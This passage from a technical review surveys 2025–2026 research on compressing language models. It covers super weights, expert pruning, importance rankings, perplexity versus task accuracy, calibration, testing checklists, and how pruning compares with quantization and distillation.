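Not every model is known to have a super weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models by removing super weights at known positions. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. In five other models, they removed the largest weights, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but their search may have missed super weights, which are not always the largest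 weights. Looking for the sudden jump in activations that a super weight causes, as Yu and colleagues did, would be a better test.

An engineer should check for these parts before pruning. A method that only counts the tokens sent to each expert could delete a super expert that is seldom used. Scores based on the magnitude of an expert's output vector are probably safer, because super experts produce extremely large outputs, but averaging over many ordinary tokens could hide a few huge values.

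### Ranking parts without explaining them

Most of this work makes little use of interpretability. REAP measures the size of an expert's output without examining what the expert computes. HOPE identifies groups of experts that work together, but not what they do. OptEP and DPMA are designed to reproduce the model's original behaviour, and would work just as well if nobody could interpret any of the experts. None of these methods uses descriptions of heads, neurons or features like those in the earlier sections.

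The work on super weights and super experts comes closer to explaining what the critical parts do, because the researchers traced how those parts affect the rest of the model. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies the function of an indispensable part. It isolates a set of weights in small models that predicts the next token from the current one alone. Removing these weights from GPT-2 large or a one-billion-parameter Pythia model badly damaged the text the model wrote, while removing an equally large random set made little or no noticeable difference.

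Bansal and colleagues also linked importance to function by finding that the important heads in OPT-66B overlapped with its induction heads. But those are the heads they would keep. They did not work out what the bottom 70% do, and heads that scored low on 14 tasks may still matter on other text. If engineers knew the function of each part, they could predict which abilities a smaller model would lose, but with only a ranking, they have to delete parts and test what remains.

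## Judging whether the smaller model still works

A model may need only a few of its neurons for any one token, but that doesn't mean an engineer can delete the rest, because the next token may need different ones. When Tigges and colleagues switched off 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, they selected the neurons afresh for every token. An invented network with four neurons shows why this matters. The table gives each neuron's activation on four inputs:

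| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French sentence | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python code | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Long division | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Medical question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Three of the four neurons are idle on each input, so switching them off for that input changes nothing. But permanently deleting any neuron spoils the output for one of the inputs. An engineer who deleted the neuron with the lowest average activation would remove D and notice the loss only after asking a medical question.

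If $S(x)$ is the set of parts that the model needs for input $x$, and no other part can take over, the engineer can safely delete only

$$\text{all parts} \;\setminus\; \bigcup_x S(x)$$

These are the parts that no input needs. Each $S(x)$ can be small even if together they cover the whole model.

Jha's study of two coding models included Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. Its router sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, leaving about 97% of them idle. Yet when Jha deleted a random half of the experts, the share of Python problems the model solved on the HumanEval+ test fell from 89.0% to 31.1%. When Jha used REAP to choose which half to delete, the score was 89.6%. The model had experts it could spare on this test, but the number idle on each token did not show how many or which ones.

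### Scoring importance on the wrong tokens

An importance score depends on which of the model's predictions the researcher measures. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied four models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Mishra held each attention head at its average output and ranked the heads by how much worse the model then predicted certain tokens. One ranking used the tokens of the final answer, and another used the tokens of the reasoning. Mishra then pruned the lowest-ranked heads and tested the models on more than 500 school mathematics problems.

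In the two smaller models, ranking heads by the final answer led to accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than ranking them by the reasoning. The final answer is a poor guide because the model has usually stated it already. Once the reasoning ends with "so she has 42 apples left", even a damaged model can repeat 42, so removing a head hardly affects the prediction. In one model, a single head received 97% of the total importance, and the order of the others was close to arbitrary. Mishra checked the two most similar published pruning methods and found that neither ranks heads by the final answer, so the result is mainly a warning to people designing new methods.

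Even with the better ranking, all four models lost about half their accuracy once 12% to 15% of their heads were removed. OPT-66B could lose about 70% of its heads before its average accuracy changed much. Multi-step reasoning may need more heads than OPT-66B's tasks did, but differences in the models' size, age and design could also explain the gap.

For the two 7-billion-parameter models, the differences between the rankings were 20.5 and −1.1 points. Mishra repeated these tests only three times, and the results varied too much to show whether the choice of tokens matters at that size. Mishra tested no larger models and no subject other than mathematics.

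Mishra also scored neurons in one of the smaller models, once on each half of the data. For single neurons, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.06, which is little better than noise. The correlation reached 0.78 only for groups of about 100 neurons. Adding up individual scores was also misleading. For all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sums implied that removing a group would improve the model's predictions, but in 45 cases it made them worse.

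Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel each other out, but the typical effect was smaller than the measurement's rounding error. The summed effects may therefore partly reflect accumulated errors. The result suggests that engineers should not delete neurons one by one using scores averaged over long solutions, but it doesn't rule out small circuits like the one for verb agreement, which Arora and colleagues found by measuring a single word choice.

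### Damage that perplexity hides or misranks

Engineers often judge a pruned model by its perplexity, which is quick to measure. Mishra advises against this because, in the larger models, the ranking by final answers gave slightly better predictions of the reasoning text even where accuracy seemed to fall. But those accuracy results are uncertain, and in one of the smaller models prediction error rose sharply as wrong answers increased.

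Jha's randomly pruned model is clearer evidence. Its perplexity on unseen code was 4.82, better than the full model's 5.38, but it solved 58 percentage points fewer problems. A perplexity test always gives the model the correct text so far. When the model writes its own code, it has to continue from its own mistakes, and the pruned model began repeating itself.

Perplexity can also rank damaged models in the wrong order. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's neurons and tested it on the names task. All 26 heads of the known circuit were still in place, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. One head that should have copied the right name gave it 5% of its attention and the wrong name 65%.

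Another version of GPT-2, with 30% of its heads removed at random, did better on the task (36.4%) but had a worse perplexity (140.1 compared with 74.6). Both perplexities are far above the original 11.5, so perplexity did reveal that something was wrong, whereas checking that the circuit's heads were still present would not have. It is less certain why the version with the better perplexity did worse on the task, because the paper describes removing the neurons with the smallest weights but attributes this result to the loss of those with the largest.

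A test on a small model may also be a poor guide to a large one. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, researchers removed enough retrieval heads from Pythia models of several sizes to take away 0.5 points of direct support for the right name. The rest of the network made up the entire loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but about 0.38 points of it remained in the 12-billion-parameter model. When the researchers instead stored these heads' weights at only 4 bits, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest.

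Those results cover only the names task, and broader tests suggest the opposite. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compressed models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones generally kept more of their performance. Both findings could be right, since compression may damage any one circuit less in a larger model while the model also repairs less of that damage. An engineer pruning a very large model would have to test that model directly.

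### Confidence and explanations

A pruned model can keep most of its accuracy while its confidence becomes a less reliable sign of whether its answers are correct. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers whose output was most similar to their input. Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points across eight datasets.

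To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by the model's confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each band:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a model is 90% confident on average in a band but gets only 70% of those answers right, the band's error is 0.2. Removing layers worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were Qwen models on sentiment analysis.

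Tropeano and colleagues also tested explanations that list the words in a prompt that mattered most to the answer. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, so the term here applies to input words rather than circuits. One test deletes the listed words, which should reduce the model's confidence if the explanation is faithful. On yes/no questions, removing eight layers from a Llama 2 model lowered its accuracy only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but the average drop in confidence after deleting the words shrank from 0.28 to 0.11.

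After pruning, explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. Some of this decline may be because the pruned models were less confident to begin with. The words listed in the explanations still matched those human annotators chose about as well as before, so a reader would have had little reason to distrust the explanations.

### What to check

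The right tests depend on the model's purpose. Someone who wants a coding tool may not care if it forgets Spanish. For a model with general uses, the evidence suggests at least these checks:

- Have the model solve problems that take several steps. When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it kept 84% of its original score on general knowledge but only 40% on reasoning.
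- Ask about rare facts as well as common ones. Standard knowledge tests are among those on which compressed models do best, and earlier research on compression found disproportionate losses on rare examples.
- Test every language that users will need. The same Llama model kept 68% of its score on multilingual and cultural questions. Studies disagree on whether languages with little training text suffer more than others.
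- Include long texts with the necessary information far from the question. A small group of heads did much of the long-distance retrieval in Mistral-7B, so short prompts might not reveal their loss.
- Test safety separately. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between retained performance and retained safety.
- Measure speed and memory on the hardware that will run the model. Removing half the individual weights left the Llama model's memory use at 20.4 GB and made it only 2% faster, because the software still stored and processed the zeros.

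Even removing whole structures doesn't guarantee a smaller file. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) describes a case where the file grew from 508 to 612 MB because the pruned model had to use a less compact storage format. The larger file can also slow the model, which has to read more data for each token it writes. The same paper reports that removing about 1% of the MLP channels cut scores on a reading test by 18 to 65 points in three model families.

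The tests also need enough questions. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, which leaves an uncertainty of 3 to 4 percentage points in Jha's comparisons. The score can also stay the same while individual answers change. After Jha removed half the Qwen model's experts, nine problems had a different outcome, some newly solved and others newly failed.

Results from one model may not apply to another. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, compared mathematics, coding and question answering in twelve models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the ability that declined most varied between models. The best method for choosing which experts to delete also varies. With half of its experts deleted, Jha's Gemma model scored 76.2% on HumanEval+ with REAP, but 89.0% when Jha ranked experts by the total weight the router gave them. With three quarters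 deleted, the Qwen model scored 78.7% with REAP but could not complete the test with the other ranking.

### Pruning and quantization at the same size

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits, so the model keeps all its parts but loses precision. Jha compared the full Qwen model with the version that had lost half its experts, storing each at several levels of precision. MBPP+ is a second set of Python problems, and all scores are percentages:

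| Model | Bits per weight, roughly | Size | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts | 4 | 11.4 GB | 90.2 | 72.0 |
| Full, first 2-bit format | 2 | 13.0 GB | 89.6 | 73.0 |
| Half the experts | 5 | 13.3 GB | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| Full, second 2-bit format | 2 | 13.5 GB | 84.8 | 75.4 |
| Full | 3 | 17.1 GB | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| Half the experts | 8 | 19.8 GB | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| Full | 4 | 22.3 GB | 88.4 | 75.9 |

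With 17 GB or more available, quantization is the safer choice. The full model at 3 bits scored 4.8 points higher on MBPP+ than the pruned model at 8 bits, which takes up more memory. With less memory available, the full model has to be quantized to about 2 bits, and pruning can then be better. Pruning had a clear advantage in only one comparison, where the pruned model at 5 bits beat the second 2-bit format by 6.7 points on HumanEval+. Its lead over the first 2-bit format could be due to chance.

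How far a model can be quantized before it is harmed probably depends on the model and the method. Cheng and colleagues found large losses at 3 bits in smaller Pythia models, but small losses at 4 bits or more. They used simple rounding, whereas Jha used a method that protects the most heavily used weights.

Pruning did not make Jha's model generate text noticeably faster. The quantized model could make up for its losses when it received feedback. After one chance to correct its failed programs using the test results, the full model solved 86.0% of all the problems at 2 bits and 85.8% at 8 bits.

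Jha then tried to make deeper pruning competitive. With three quarters of the experts removed, calibrating on the model's own answers raised the HumanEval+ score from 78.7% to 81.7%. Protecting the experts that mattered most for general text raised it to 82.9%. Both scores were still more than six points below that of the better 2-bit version of the full model.

The pruned model may have failed some problems because they needed particular experts that pruning had deleted. If so, the full model should rely on the deleted experts more for those problems than for the ones the pruned model could still solve. The deleted experts received about half of the router's weight on average, and the difference between the two groups of problems was only 1.0 percentage point, which is consistent with chance. Jha concludes that deep pruning causes a diffuse loss of capacity that better selection of experts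 cannot repair. But on MBPP+ alone, the difference was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so specific experts may account for some of the failures.

Additional training helped more than better selection. Jha fine-tuned the router and other shared parts on the full model's answers, leaving the remaining experts unchanged. This raised the HumanEval+ score from 78.7% to 84.1%, recovering about half the loss.

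### Distillation and longer training

In distillation, engineers train a small model, the student, to imitate a large one. The student often starts as a pruned copy of the large model. Von Rad and colleagues compared this approach with pruning and quantization on Llama 3.1 8B. The knowledge and reasoning columns show how much of the original score remained:

| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory in use | Tokens per second | Time to produce |
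|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20.4 GB | 41,498 | – |
| Half the weights removed, no fixed pattern | 83.7% | 40.2% | 20.4 GB | 42,337 | 41 seconds |
| Two of every four weights removed | 61.1% | 30.7% | 20.4 GB | 71,194 | 41 seconds |
| 4-bit quantization | 99.8% | 87.4% | 10.5 GB | 38,150 | 17 minutes |
| Narrower model, then distillation | 95.1% | 61.4% | 13.7 GB | 68,595 | about 120 hours |

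Quantization kept the most ability and used the least memory, though the quantized model processed slightly fewer tokens per second than the original. Pruning in the regular two-in-four pattern, which GPUs can speed up, did the most damage. Distillation produced a fast model with good general knowledge, but it kept less than half of the original's score for following instructions. Producing it also took about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, which only a large cluster has, so the methods differ greatly in the hardware they need.

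Another option is to train a small model from scratch. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it in several different ways, and retrained each smaller model on another 50 billion. They compared the results with models of the same reduced architecture trained from random weights.

With 50 billion training tokens each, the pruned models always did better than the new ones. Those pruned by removing whole structures led by 3.7 to 8.8 points in average accuracy. After training on all 250 billion tokens, the new models beat two of the structurally pruned models by 1.2 and 1.8 points but trailed the other two by 0.6 and 1.4. Models pruned by removing individual weights without a fixed pattern still led by about one point, but they run no faster on ordinary hardware. In a separate comparison with 50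 billion tokens each, the benefit of pruning almost disappeared when the researchers removed about 81% of the model.

Equal numbers of tokens do not mean equal computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the structurally pruned models have about 4.5 billion parameters:

$$\frac{8 \times 200 + 4.5 \times 50}{4.5 \times 250} \approx 1.6$$

The whole pruning process therefore took about 1.6 times as much computation as training the small model for longer. Structural pruning offers little benefit to someone who must first train the large model. But someone who can download the large model doesn't have to train it, so the relevant comparison is the one at 50 billion tokens.

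### Whether it helps to know what a part does

There seems to be no clear case from 2025 or 2026 in which knowing what part of a model does, beyond its importance score, produced a better small model. Researchers are interested in the idea, and *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026), for example, proposes using interpretability to decide how to allocate a compression budget. Weight-sparse training is not such a case, because Gao and colleagues found that it makes circuits simpler but reduces capability.

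Task-Circuit Quantization, a 2025 method that *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* cites, identifies the weights that matter for a task and stores them more precisely than the rest. This requires knowing where the task's computation takes place, but not what each weight contributes to it.

Jha tried to select experts that specialize in code by dividing each expert's contribution on code by its contribution on general text. If one expert contributes 10 on both, and another contributes 0.2 on code and 0.05 on general text, their ratios are 1 and 4, so this method favors the second even though the first contributes far more to coding. When Jha used it to choose which half of the Qwen model's experts to keep, the HumanEval+ score fell to 20.1%, lower than with random deletion. Jha attributes this to the method discarding experts that every kind of text needs, such as those for syntax and formatting.

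Mishra found a similar result with neurons. To find neurons specific to reasoning, Mishra subtracted each neuron's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning text. Removing the top 1% by this measure raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the top 1% by ordinary importance raised it by 0.70. An engineer who protected only the "reasoning-specific" neurons would therefore leave more important ones unprotected. Both studies used crude measures of function, so understanding each part in detail might still help.

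Choosing better calibration text has been more successful. Von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights of the Llama model using mathematics and science questions instead of general web text. The pruned model scored 55% on school mathematics, compared with 36.9% when pruned using web text and 76.8% for the full model. Choosing the questions required knowing what the model would be used for, but not what any of its weights did.
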